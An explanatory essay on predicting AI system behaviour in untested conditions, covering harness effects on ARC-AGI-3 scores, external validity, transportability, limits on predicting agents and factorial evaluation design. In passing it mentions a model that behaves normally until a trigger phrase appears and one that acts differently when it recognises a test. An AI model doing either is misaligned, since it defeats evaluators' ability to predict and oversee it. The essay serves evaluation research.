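# Predicting an AI system's behaviour in untested training and deployment conditions from a fixed set of trials

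## What is extrapolated, and from which trials?

Developers and outside evaluators test an AI system in a limited number of settings, and people then rely on it in many others. Nobody can test every setting, because the same model can run with different instructions, tools and users, and its developer can retrain it on new data or with a new reward. Anyone deciding whether to release, buy or restrict the system therefore has to use the existing trials to predict its behaviour in untested settings. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences face the same problem when they apply a study's results to people or places outside it, and they have developed many of the methods for handling it.

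Results for a single model in September 2026 show how much the setting can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools and passes text between model calls. Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

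The two headline figures also differ in a second respect, the amount of reasoning that the evaluators allowed. The 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize's full results make the comparison cleaner:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
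| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

### Systems, conditions and cells

A *system* is a trained model. Its *training regime* is the data, algorithm, reward, model size and random seed that produced it, and its *deployment context* is the users, tasks, instructions, tools and surrounding software it works with. A *factor* is a feature that an experimenter varies on purpose, and each value it takes is a *level*. In this table, ARC Prize varied two factors, harness (two levels) and reasoning effort (six levels). Each combination of levels is a *cell*, so there are twelve cells. A *trial* is one run of the system in one cell, with a recorded outcome. A *condition* is one complete setting of everything that varies in training, testing or use, whether or not any study included it. The *target condition* is the untested condition for which somebody wants a prediction.

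The *main effect* of a factor is the average change in the outcome when that factor changes, taken over the levels of the other factors. Averaged over the six effort levels, the move from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raises Astra's score by about 54 points. The size of that gain depends on effort, because going from low to max effort adds 45 points under the Standard harness and less than one point under the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who had studied reasoning effort only under the Provider Adapter would have concluded that effort hardly matters. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, the two factors have an *interaction*. Some of the interaction here is unavoidable, since a score of 98% leaves little room to rise. A later section covers how to measure interactions properly.

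OpenAI had described the mechanism two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, the summarising of long conversations. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the same game again. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra suggest the same effect.

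ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model does with the features its own maker designed for it, so neither harness gives the "real" score. Quoting a score without naming its harness can mislead readers. The most widely shared comparison after the launch was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW made the same comparison in its own launch coverage, but its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The two scores therefore differed in both model and harness. Under the Standard harness alone, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a smaller but still very large gap.

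### Three tested cells and a blank one

ARC Prize had a result for every cell of its table, but most decisions are made with less data. Suppose a developer trains a model under regime A and again under regime B. Evaluators count how often the regime A version misbehaves in two deployment contexts, X and Y, but they test the regime B version only in X, so the result for regime B in context Y is missing.

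| | Context X | Context Y |
|---|---|---|
| Regime A | 2% | 4% |
| Regime B | 10% | ? |

The natural assumption, that context Y affects regime B as it affected regime A, gives two different predictions depending on how the effect is measured. Context Y raised the rate in regime A from 2% to 4%. If that counts as adding two percentage points, regime B's rate would rise from 10% to 12%, but if it counts as doubling, the rate would rise to 20%.

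A third description uses *odds*, the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence, p/(1−p). Under regime A, the odds of misbehaviour rise from 0.02/0.98 in context X to 0.04/0.96 in context Y, a factor of 2.04 called the *odds ratio*. Under regime B, the odds in context X are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying them by 2.04 gives 0.227, which corresponds to a probability of 0.227/1.227, or 18.5%. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, the *log-odds*, because multiplying the odds by a constant then becomes adding a constant. Here, context Y adds 0.71 to the log-odds under either regime. Log-odds can also take any value, so adding to them never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.

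All three predictions assume that the context has "the same" effect under both regimes, and each fits the three observed rates perfectly. If the company's limit for release were 15%, regime B would pass under the first prediction and fail under the other two. Whether context and regime interact also depends on the scale used. If the rate in the blank cell is 12%, there is an interaction in odds but not in percentage points, and if it is 18.5%, there is an interaction in percentage points but not in odds.

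Medical statisticians have argued over this choice since at least the 1950s. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) works through real data on a treatment for high blood pressure. Without treatment, patients at mild risk had 15 strokes per 1,000 within five years, and patients at moderate risk had 200 per 1,000. Treatment multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so it prevented 6 strokes per 1,000 in the mild group and 80 per 1,000 in the moderate group. If a doctor had known only the mild group's results and the moderate group's untreated risk of 20%, assuming an equal difference would have led to a prediction of 19.4% with treatment. Assuming an equal ratio would have led to 12%, which was correct, but the doctor could not have known that from the mild group's data. Subtracting the moderate group's 8-point reduction from the mild group's untreated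 risk of 1.5% would give a negative risk, which is impossible.

Ratios are not a safe choice, because the prediction depends on whether one counts failures or successes. Regime A's misbehaviour rate doubles from 2% to 4% in context Y, and doubling regime B's 10% gives 20%. But regime A's share of clean trials falls from 98% to 96%, a factor of 0.98, and applying that factor to regime B's 90% gives 88.2% clean trials and 11.8% misbehaviour. Odds ratios avoid this problem, since swapping the labels only inverts the ratio. Colnet and colleagues tie the choice of measure to how the effect comes about. In a model they take from Russian roulette, a harmful exposure gives everyone who would otherwise have been fine the same extra chance of a bad outcome, so the ratio of successes stays constant. If context Y worked like that, adding one more independent chance to misbehave, 11.8% would be the right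 prediction. An evaluator can't tell this from the three rates alone and would need some knowledge of how context Y affects the model.

### Why more trials do not fill the blank

The prediction for the blank cell is subject to two kinds of error. *Sampling error* arises because each observed rate comes from a finite number of trials and would differ a little if the trials were repeated. *Extrapolation error* arises because the rule used to predict the target condition from those rates may be wrong.

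Suppose the evaluators ran 1,000 trials in each of the three cells. The usual 95% interval around the prediction of 12% runs from about 9.6% to 14.4%, and the interval around 20% from about 11% to 35%. The intervals overlap, so the disagreement between the two rules is easy to miss. With 100,000 trials per cell, the intervals shrink to 11.8–12.2% and roughly 19–21%. Both predictions are now precise, but at least one is wrong. A few hundred trials of regime B in context Y would do more to distinguish between the two rules than another million in the cells already tested.

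*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, introduces a guide to the statistics of AI evaluation. It separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample, so two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Repeating each question reduces the uncertainty in the first measure, and adding questions reduces the extra uncertainty in the second. Both remain sampling problems as long as the new questions come from the same population and the model runs in the same way, which excludes a new harness or training regime.

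Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that when two accounts agree on everything observable and differ only about a hidden attribute, such as an applicant's diligence, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. The same is true of the rate in a blank cell until someone runs a trial there. Unlike diligence, however, that rate can usually be measured by running trials in the cell.

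### Inside the tested range and beyond it

Extrapolation in the strict sense means predicting beyond the range of the data. Filling a gap within that range is interpolation, which is usually safer. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, explain why with an example from American politics. Researchers can use past data to estimate roughly how far a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same fitted equation will also produce an estimate and a confidence interval for a rise of 200 points, but the interval is correct only if the equation still holds at that level of inflation. A straight line and a curve may fit the data equally well yet give very different predictions outside its range.

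They also prove a bound on the disagreement. Let g₁ and g₂ be two models that give about the same prediction at the centre of the data, X*, and let x be the target. On the way from X* to x, the first model's prediction can change by at most its steepest slope, L₁, times the distance, and the second's by at most L₂ times the distance. As the models started from the same place, they can end up no further apart than the sum:

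|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · |x − X*|

The most that two models can disagree thus grows in proportion to the distance from the data, and choosing the better-fitting model does not help, because both fit. They may still agree far from the data, but both could be wrong. The proof also assumes that slopes are bounded, which excludes sudden jumps. An AI system that behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its instructions would break that assumption at any distance from the data.

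Astra's scores also show that interpolating between tested settings can fail. Suppose ARC Prize had skipped the "low" reasoning-effort setting under the Standard harness. If effort is treated as an ordered scale, the neighbouring settings, which scored 35.2% and 38.6%, would have suggested a score near 37%. The actual score was 17.5%. ARC Prize gives only one score for each combination of effort setting and harness, so chance may account for part of the dip.

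With more than one factor, it is harder to see where the tested range ends, because a combination can be an extrapolation even when each of its levels has appeared in some trial. In the four-cell example, if the cells are drawn as the corners of a square, the three tested corners form a triangle and the fourth lies outside it. The blank cell may still look like a gap within the tested range because the evaluators tested both regimes and both contexts.

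### The term "external validity"

Social scientists call this topic external validity. The psychologist Donald Campbell defined it in 1957 by asking to what populations, settings and variables an experimental effect can be generalised. Its counterpart, internal validity, concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself. In *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) define external validity by whether a causal relationship persists when the people, the setting, the treatment or the way of measuring changes. They insist that validity is a property of inferences, never of designs or methods. On that view, one can ask whether the claim that Astra will do equally well in a customer's own software is externally valid, but not whether ARC-AGI-3 is.

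AI researchers adopted the term "external validity" but changed its meaning. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (2022) applied it to the common problem that new methods often do worse than expected on datasets similar to the benchmarks in the papers that introduced them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean whether an evaluation generalises across environments or settings, and links the growing interest in it to concern about spurious correlations and about data that differ from the training data. Mukundan and colleagues extend it to the people, time periods and workflows of actual use, and note that the voluntary guidance accompanying NIST's AI risk framework already distinguishes external from internal validity.

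*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is closest to the original sense. It concerns experiments in which some participants get access to an AI system and others do not. The paper adopts the framework of Shadish, Cook and Campbell and treats the result of a single study as information about one specific configuration.

Campbell's question was about an effect, while the newer usage is often about a score. In the four-cell example, Campbell's question is whether moving from context X to context Y changes regime B's behaviour as it changed regime A's. The newer question is whether regime B's score stays at 10% in context Y. If the blank cell turned out to be 12%, the change of context would have had the same effect on both regimes in percentage points, but regime B's score would not have stayed the same.

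## When do tested conditions license a prediction for an untested one?

Predicting behaviour in an untested condition requires both trials and an assumption that links that condition to the tested ones. Three kinds of assumption are in common use. Evaluators can draw the tested conditions at random from a population that contains the target condition. They can assume that behaviour stays the same across conditions that share certain features, such as task length. Or they can assume a formula for how the factors combine. Every prediction for regime B in context Y relied on such a formula.

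Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that most writing on the subject lists "threats", the things that may go wrong when a result is applied to a new setting, and rarely gives the conditions under which applying it is sound. They think this is partly because researchers look prudent when they name a threat but invite attack when they state an assumption, so they "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

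### Drawing the conditions at random

Suppose a company's model runs in 2,000 customers' products, each with its own instructions, tools and users. If evaluators choose 50 of these settings at random and test the model in each, the average failure rate over the 50 estimates the average over all 2,000, and they can calculate the margin of error with standard statistics. The evaluators don't need to know why the settings differ. An untested 51st setting, also picked at random, has at most a 1 in 51 chance of having a higher failure rate than all the others, since each of the 51 is equally likely to have the highest.

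The guarantee covers settings drawn at random from that list. It does not cover a customer singled out because its business is unusual, or customers who sign up next year. Statisticians use *generalisability* for applying a result from a sample to the population it came from, and *transportability* for applying it to a different population. *Improving trial generalizability using observational studies* (2020) and *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) both draw this distinction. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, regard the step from a random sample to its own population as well understood after two centuries of statistics. Predictions about AI systems mostly require transportability, because benchmark authors seldom draw their tasks at random from future use,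 and a training regime that a developer invents next month was not on the list when the trials took place.

### Reweighting the tested cases

Suppose a system fails 1% of short tasks and 8% of long ones. The test set is 80% short and 20% long, so the overall failure rate in testing is

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 8% = 2.4%

In deployment, 30% of the tasks are short and 70% are long. If the rate within each kind of task stays the same, the overall rate becomes

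0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 8% = 5.9%

The system has not changed, yet it fails more than twice as often. In general, let z be the kind of case, P(failure | z) the failure rate among tested cases of that kind, and P*(z) that kind's share of the target condition. Then, summing over all kinds,

P*(failure) = Σ P(failure | z) · P*(z)

Demographers have used this calculation, which they call standardisation, for about a century. Weighting each long trial by 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 and each short one by 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 gives the same answer. The heavy weights make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 trials, 200 of them long, the 95% interval around 2.4% runs from about 1.5% to 3.3%, but the interval around 5.9% runs from about 3.3% to 8.5%, because the 200 long trials now determine most of the estimate.

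The calculation rests on two assumptions. *Invariance* means that the relation between the chosen features and behaviour is the same in the tested and target conditions, so long tasks fail at 8% in both. *Overlap* means that every kind of case in the target condition also occurs in the trials. Medical statisticians make the same assumptions when they apply a trial's results to patients outside it, and call them conditional exchangeability and positivity of trial participation. According to *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018), researchers must judge both from their knowledge of the subject. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) treats overlap as testable in principle, though hard to check when there are many features, and describes invariance as "often a strong and untestable assumption". AI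 evaluators have an advantage because they can often run a few trials in the target condition and compare the rates.

Overlap fails when deployment includes a kind of task that no trial covered. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022) gives a medical example. A trial in people with a body mass index above 35 can't be reweighted to represent people who are merely at risk of obesity, because no one in that group has an index that high. In the task example, suppose 30% of deployment tasks are short, 65% are long and 5% need a tool that the system never had in testing. The short and long tasks contribute 0.3% + 5.2% = 5.5% to the overall failure rate. The system might fail none of the new tasks or all of them, so the overall rate is between 5.5% and 10.5%.

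Evaluators can narrow the claim to the tasks they covered, as Colnet and colleagues suggest for patients excluded by a trial's entry rules, or add an assumption about the new tool. They may need to do neither if the evidence supports only a range but the planned action is justified throughout it, which is the check Mukundan and colleagues propose. Here, a company with a release limit of 15% could go ahead at either end of the range.

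Overlap can also fail by chance. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) notes that a finite trial may contain few or no cases of some kind, even if every kind could have been included. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of task, so a test set of 1,000 tasks must miss at least 24 of them.

Predicting a change requires weaker assumptions than predicting a level. Suppose the rates of 1% and 8% come from a revised system prompt, and the old prompt gave 3% and 10%. The revision lowers the failure rate by two percentage points for both short and long tasks, so we can predict the same reduction for any mix of them without knowing the deployment shares. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) ranks the possible assumptions from the strict one, that like cases have the same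 outcomes in both populations, to the weaker one, that the treatment has the same effect on them. Even then, according to *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022), researchers must measure every feature that both alters the effect and differs between the trial and the target. As with interactions, whether a feature alters the effect depends on the scale. In relative terms, the revised prompt cuts the failure rate by two-thirds for short tasks but only one-fifth for long ones.

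### Which features to reweight by

The reweighting formula produces a number for any feature, including features for which invariance fails. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results are to be applied in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, reweighting by age gives the right answer. But suppose nobody recorded age, and the researchers have only a score for language skills, which varies with age but has no influence on the treatment or its outcome. If the scores differ between the cities, the researchers can't tell from the recorded data which of two explanations is right. New Yorkers may be older, in which case the effect of the treatment may differ too. Or the two cities may have the same ages and New Yorkers may learn the language earlier, in which case the effect is identical and reweighting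 by language would give the wrong answer.

Task length may be a stand-in of this sort. Suppose that what makes the system fail is the number of steps a task requires. It fails 0.5% of tasks with few steps and 10.5% of tasks with many. In the test set, 5% of short tasks and 75% of long tasks need many steps, which reproduces the rates of 1% and 8%. The deployment logs record only that 70% of tasks are long. At least three accounts of the change fit those logs:

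| What differs in deployment | Share of tasks with many steps | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users write longer instructions for the same work | 19% | 2.4% |
| More tasks are long, and tasks of a given length need as many steps as before | 54% | 5.9% |
| Users bring more work with many steps, and length depends on steps as before | 88% | 9.3% |

Under the first account, the unadjusted test result is correct. *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (Deng, Kyrki and Baumann, 2025) provides the calculation for the last one. In the tests, 78.9% of many-step tasks and 6.2% of few-step tasks are long. If those percentages also hold in deployment, then for 70% of all tasks there to be long, the share of tasks with many steps must be (0.700 − 0.062)/(0.789 − 0.062), or about 88%.

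Deng and colleagues also simulated the effect of ignoring the problem. Their software agents chose actions based on a stand-in for the real context, after the mix of contexts had shifted. Agents that transferred old data through this wrong variable, by reusing the old relation between stand-in and reward, did worse than agents that started with no data. They kept losing reward at a steady rate, while the agents without old data lost less and less as they learned.

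Pearl and Bareinboim's *selection diagrams* make such accounts explicit. An analyst starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and adds a square node, S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Leaving out an arrow from S is a claim of invariance. In the age example, S points to age and nowhere else. Let X be the treatment, Y the outcome and Z age, and write do(x) for an experimenter's setting X to the value x, as opposed to merely observing it. Once the analyst fixes X and Z, no path of influence leads from S to Y, and this permits the *transport formula*:

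P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

The first factor comes from the experiment in Los Angeles and the second from a census of New York. This is the earlier reweighting formula with an added condition for when an analyst may use it.

The condition also matters for features that arise during a run. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss variables that the treatment affects, such as a biological marker on the causal path to a disease. The weights must then reflect the marker's distribution under that treatment in the new population. Conversation length is a feature of this kind, because a chatbot's answers influence how long the user continues. Evaluators who reweight a new version's results by the conversation lengths its predecessor produced are using the wrong weights.

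### A result that cannot be transported

Bareinboim and Pearl also prove that for some diagrams no formula exists. Their smallest case has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden variable that affects both, and an S pointing at the outcome. For example, suppose an AI model has a fast mode and a careful mode. Each mode suits a different half of the tasks, but nobody records which mode suits which task. In the laboratory, a run fails exactly when the mode does not suit the task. Evaluators know that forcing either mode on everyone makes half the runs fail, and that users who choose for themselves always choose the mode that suits their task. The company then installs new surrounding software, and every run fails even though users choose as they did before.

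The new software may have swapped the two modes, so that anyone who asks for "fast" gets "careful", or it may have broken both. If the company now forces the "fast" setting on everyone, half the runs will succeed under the first explanation and none under the second. The laboratory experiments and deployment records are identical either way, so no prediction calculated from them can be right in both cases. The problem arises because users did not choose modes at random, and the suitability of each task is hidden. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, the deployment records alone would have shown how often "fast" fails. As it is, the company has to force the setting on a few tasks and measure how often they fail.

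Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm that derives a transport formula from a selection diagram, and they prove that it fails only when no formula exists for that diagram. The result depends on the diagram being right, and drawing it correctly requires knowing where the two conditions may differ. A change in the mix of users may affect only one or two variables, but retraining a model might alter its response to anything. An analyst who cannot rule this out has to draw an arrow from S to every variable, and Pearl and Bareinboim note that nothing then carries over from one population to the other. Predicting across training regimes therefore requires some positive reason to believe that particular mechanisms stay the same after retraining.

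It may still be possible to predict a range when an exact answer is not available. Felekis and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with an interval calculated from a limit on how far the mechanisms may have shifted. Their method gives intervals even without data from the target. In their tests on simulated systems and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value, provided the limit was at least as large as the actual shift. Without data from the target, however, that limit has to be assumed.

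### Assuming how factors combine

Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis because they allow any variable to alter the effect of any other. They add that an analyst who is willing to assume that certain interactions are absent can transport more findings to new conditions. A causal diagram for the two training regimes and two contexts would have one arrow from regime to misbehaviour and one from context to misbehaviour. Those arrows are compatible with any rate of misbehaviour for regime B in context Y, so the prediction of 18.5% also needed the assumption of a constant odds ratio.

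Three observed cells cannot test that assumption, because an additive model of a two-by-two table has three unknowns: a starting level, an effect of regime and an effect of context. A larger table can provide enough observations to test it. With three regimes and three contexts, the additive model has five unknowns, so filling eight of the nine cells leaves three observations for checking the model. A good fit in those eight cells makes the prediction for the ninth more credible but cannot guarantee it, since the ninth combination may behave differently.

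### What behaviour leaves undetermined

A system that pursues a goal may be easier to predict, because an observer who has inferred its goal and knowledge can use them to work out what it would do in other conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much such an observer can predict, using *structural causal models*. Such a model consists of observed variables, hidden variables, a function that computes each observed variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the hidden variables. An intervention replaces one function with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if Z is blood pressure, do(Z = 1) sets it to 1 regardless of what normally determines it.

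Bellot and colleagues treat an AI system as if it contained a model of this kind and always took the decision with the highest expected utility according to it. They make no claim about what is physically inside the network; the internal model only has to account for the system's behaviour. They also assume *grounding*, which means that for every decision d the internal model assigns the same probabilities to all the observed variables as the real training environment does:

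P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

Here V is the full set of observed variables, and the hat marks the system's internal model. The observer knows these probabilities exactly, as if from unlimited trials, and knows what the system is trying to maximise. Only the internal model is unknown. A system is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because under every internal model that fits the data, some other decision is better. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

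Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and blood pressure Z also takes the values 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, whom neither the system nor the observer can tell apart. The question is what the system will choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1, first in training and then with the second drug, according to two possible internal models:

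| Patient type | Z in training | Y in training | Y with Z fixed at 1, model 1 | Y with Z fixed at 1, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share doing well | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Both models match the training data perfectly, and treatment 1 is better in training. With the second drug, a system with model 1 would choose treatment 1 and a system with model 2 would choose treatment 0. We could not find out which model a system has by observing it longer in training.

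The range of possible preferences follows from the table. Patients of types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them and every grounded model makes the same predictions about them. Over the whole population, they give treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2, because type 1 does well only on that treatment. The other 60% of patients had Z = 0, and the training data do not determine what would happen to them at Z = 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, all of them do badly on it and well on treatment 0, which contributes −0.6. The advantage of treatment 1 can therefore be as low as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. By the same reasoning, the advantage of treatment 0 can be as low as −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

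Theorem 1 of the paper turns this reasoning into a general test. Let c be the information the system has when it decides and z the value that the intervention imposes. Among the training cases with decision d, let k(d) be the share in which c and z both held, m(d) the share in which z did not hold, and u(d) the average utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, where both held. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

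u(d) · k(d) / (k(d) + m(d)) > (u(d*) · k(d*) + m(d*)) / (k(d*) + m(d*))

The first fraction is the worst d could do after the intervention, assuming a utility of 0 in every case the training data don't cover. The second is the best d* could do, assuming a utility of 1 in those cases. The medical system receives no information about the patient, so both denominators equal 1 and the formula reduces to the sums above.

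The quantity that matters most is how often the imposed value already occurred in training. Take the simple case without c, let p be that frequency, the same under both treatments, and let g be the advantage of one treatment over the other among the patients who had the imposed value. The lowest possible advantage after the intervention is then

p · g − (1 − p)

In the example, p is 0.4. All patients with Z = 1 did well on treatment 1 and half of them did well on treatment 0, so g is 0.5. If Z had been 1 for 80% of patients with the same g, the bound would be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. The bound is positive when p exceeds 1/(1 + g), which is two thirds here. Since g cannot exceed 1, the observer in this simple case can exclude a decision only if the value imposed by the intervention held in more than half of training, however consistent the system's record.

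### Competence, optimality and what else could narrow the bounds

Grounding requires a competent system, and the choice rule requires one that always maximises. These assumptions exclude many systems, including those that have mistaken beliefs about their training environment, sometimes pick the worse option by accident, or choose differently when a request is reworded. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the system tried every decision in training and that the observer records the quantity the system actually maximises. A model that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested would give the observer data about the wrong condition.

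Relaxing these assumptions makes prediction harder. If the system's internal probabilities may differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the system maximises its own notion of health, which is favourable in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded outcome is, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. With no known link between its goal and the recorded outcome, they drop to −1, the lowest value the utility scale allows. They also drop to −1 if the system learns that the mechanism behind blood pressure has changed but not how. Each relaxation adds internal models that fit the data, so the negative result also holds for less ideal systems. However, a positive result, that a system will not take some dangerous decision, holds only if the system is as competent and consistent as the theorem requires.

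A sceptic could reasonably object that the theorem allows too many internal models. It treats all models that fit the data equally, however odd, and does not specify how probable each one is. Training may rarely produce a model like Model 2, which reverses the ranking of the treatments for patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed. But a preference for simple or smooth models is a further assumption that needs its own evidence, and developers do find training runs that give the same results on every test and different results elsewhere.

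Further assumptions can tighten the bounds in the medical example. Suppose the observer knows that, in the system's internal model, fixing Z at 1 never turns a good outcome into a bad one. The lower bounds then rise from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.2 and −0.6, which is still too low to exclude a treatment. Suppose instead that, in the internal model, no hidden trait of the patient influences both blood pressure and outcome. Patients who happened to have Z = 1 in training then show what would happen to anyone with Z = 1, so the advantage of treatment 1 is exactly 0.5 and the system is strongly predictable. Bellot and colleagues find that the bounds also tighten in an intermediate case, where the independence holds only once the observer takes a further recorded variable into account.

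New data can also help. Theorem 2 covers a system grounded in several environments, where an experimenter has set some of the variables in each, and its bounds are at least as tight as those from one environment. In the medical case, a trial in which patients take the second drug would show which treatment the system prefers. Knowing the mix of cases in the new environment helps less. If an older population has Z = 1 in 90% of cases, for unknown reasons, the bounds for patients with Z = 1 are −0.55 and −1, and the observer still can't rule out either treatment. Different kinds of trial therefore help more than repeated ones, and a direct test of transfer helps most when it sets the variable that the deployment will change.

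The remaining source of evidence is the system's internals. Bellot and colleagues hope their results will strengthen the case for designing systems with known world models or inferring the world models that existing systems use. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such work can currently support. If a pattern of activity inside a language model predicts that it will refuse a request, researchers have found a correlation. If they alter that activity and refusals change, they have shown an effect on the prompts they tried. Neither finding establishes that the same mechanism will govern refusals under a new kind of attack. Internal evidence can rule out some of the world models that a system's behaviour leaves open, but applying it to an untested condition still requires assuming that the mechanism stays the same there.

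## How is an evaluation designed when many conditions vary?

The conditions evaluators choose to test determine which assumptions about the untested conditions they can check. Evaluators can start from a baseline and change one factor at a time. Suppose there are three factors: whether the model has web tools, whether it is told to act independently, and whether it is told that its reasoning is private. This plan needs four conditions, the baseline and one for each change. With 800 trials split equally among them, evaluators estimate each effect by comparing the 200 trials with that change to the 200 baseline trials.

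They could instead test all eight combinations with 100 trials each. Four of the eight cells have web tools and four do not, so they can estimate the effect of tools by comparing 400 trials with 400. The same 800 trials estimate the effects of the other two factors just as precisely. To match that precision, the one-at-a-time plan would need 400 trials in each of its four cells, or 1,600 in total. With twelve factors, it would need 6.5 times as many trials as the combined design. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of treatment components for depression that needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of any one component. Seven separate experiments with the same power would need about that many each, or more than 4,400 people.

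Changing one factor at a time also misses interactions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for software testers, describes a router that fails only when it uses a particular protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate. A tester who tries that protocol in light traffic, and then the usual protocol in heavy traffic, never sees the failure.

### Testing every combination

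A *full factorial* design includes every combination of factor levels, so evaluators can estimate every main effect and every interaction. Each added two-level factor doubles the number of combinations, from 32 with five factors to 4,096 with twelve. Factors with more levels increase the number faster. The largest study in this section varied twelve factors with between two and eight levels each, which makes 7,372,800 combinations.

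A large factorial experiment mostly measures interactions among three or more factors. With five two-level factors, its 32 cells estimate 5 main effects, 10 two-factor interactions and 16 higher-order interactions. With twelve factors, 4,017 of the 4,095 effects involve three or more factors. The textbook chapter *Fractional factorial designs* calls this probably wasteful, on the principle that few effects matter and the complicated ones are usually small.

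### Testing a fraction, and what it confuses

A *fractional factorial* includes only a planned subset of the cells. Evaluators who can afford four of the eight cells in the example might choose these:

| Web tools | Told to act independently | Reasoning described as private | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 7% |
| yes | no | no | 7% |
| no | yes | no | 7% |
| yes | yes | yes | 19% |

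The average rate is 13% in the two cells with private reasoning and 7% in the other two, but privacy may or may not cause this difference, because at least two explanations fit all four cells exactly. In the first, the rate starts at 1% and each of the three features adds six percentage points. In the second, privacy has no effect, and the rate is 7% unless the model has both the tools and the instruction to act independently, when it rises to 19%. Removing the privacy statement from the last cell would lower the rate to 13% under the first explanation and leave it at 19% under the second.

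Statisticians call this *aliasing*: the design cannot distinguish one effect from another. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* shows how to find the aliases of a design. Write +1 for a feature that is present and −1 for one that is absent. In every row of the table, the third column is then the product of the first two, and that product is also what an analyst uses to calculate the interaction between them. If c₃ is the effect of the third factor and c₁₂ the interaction of the first two, the calculation that seems to give c₃ really gives

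c₃ + c₁₂

The other two factors have the same problem, since the first column is the product of the second and third, and the second is the product of the first and third. Attributing the result to privacy therefore requires assuming that the interaction is negligible.

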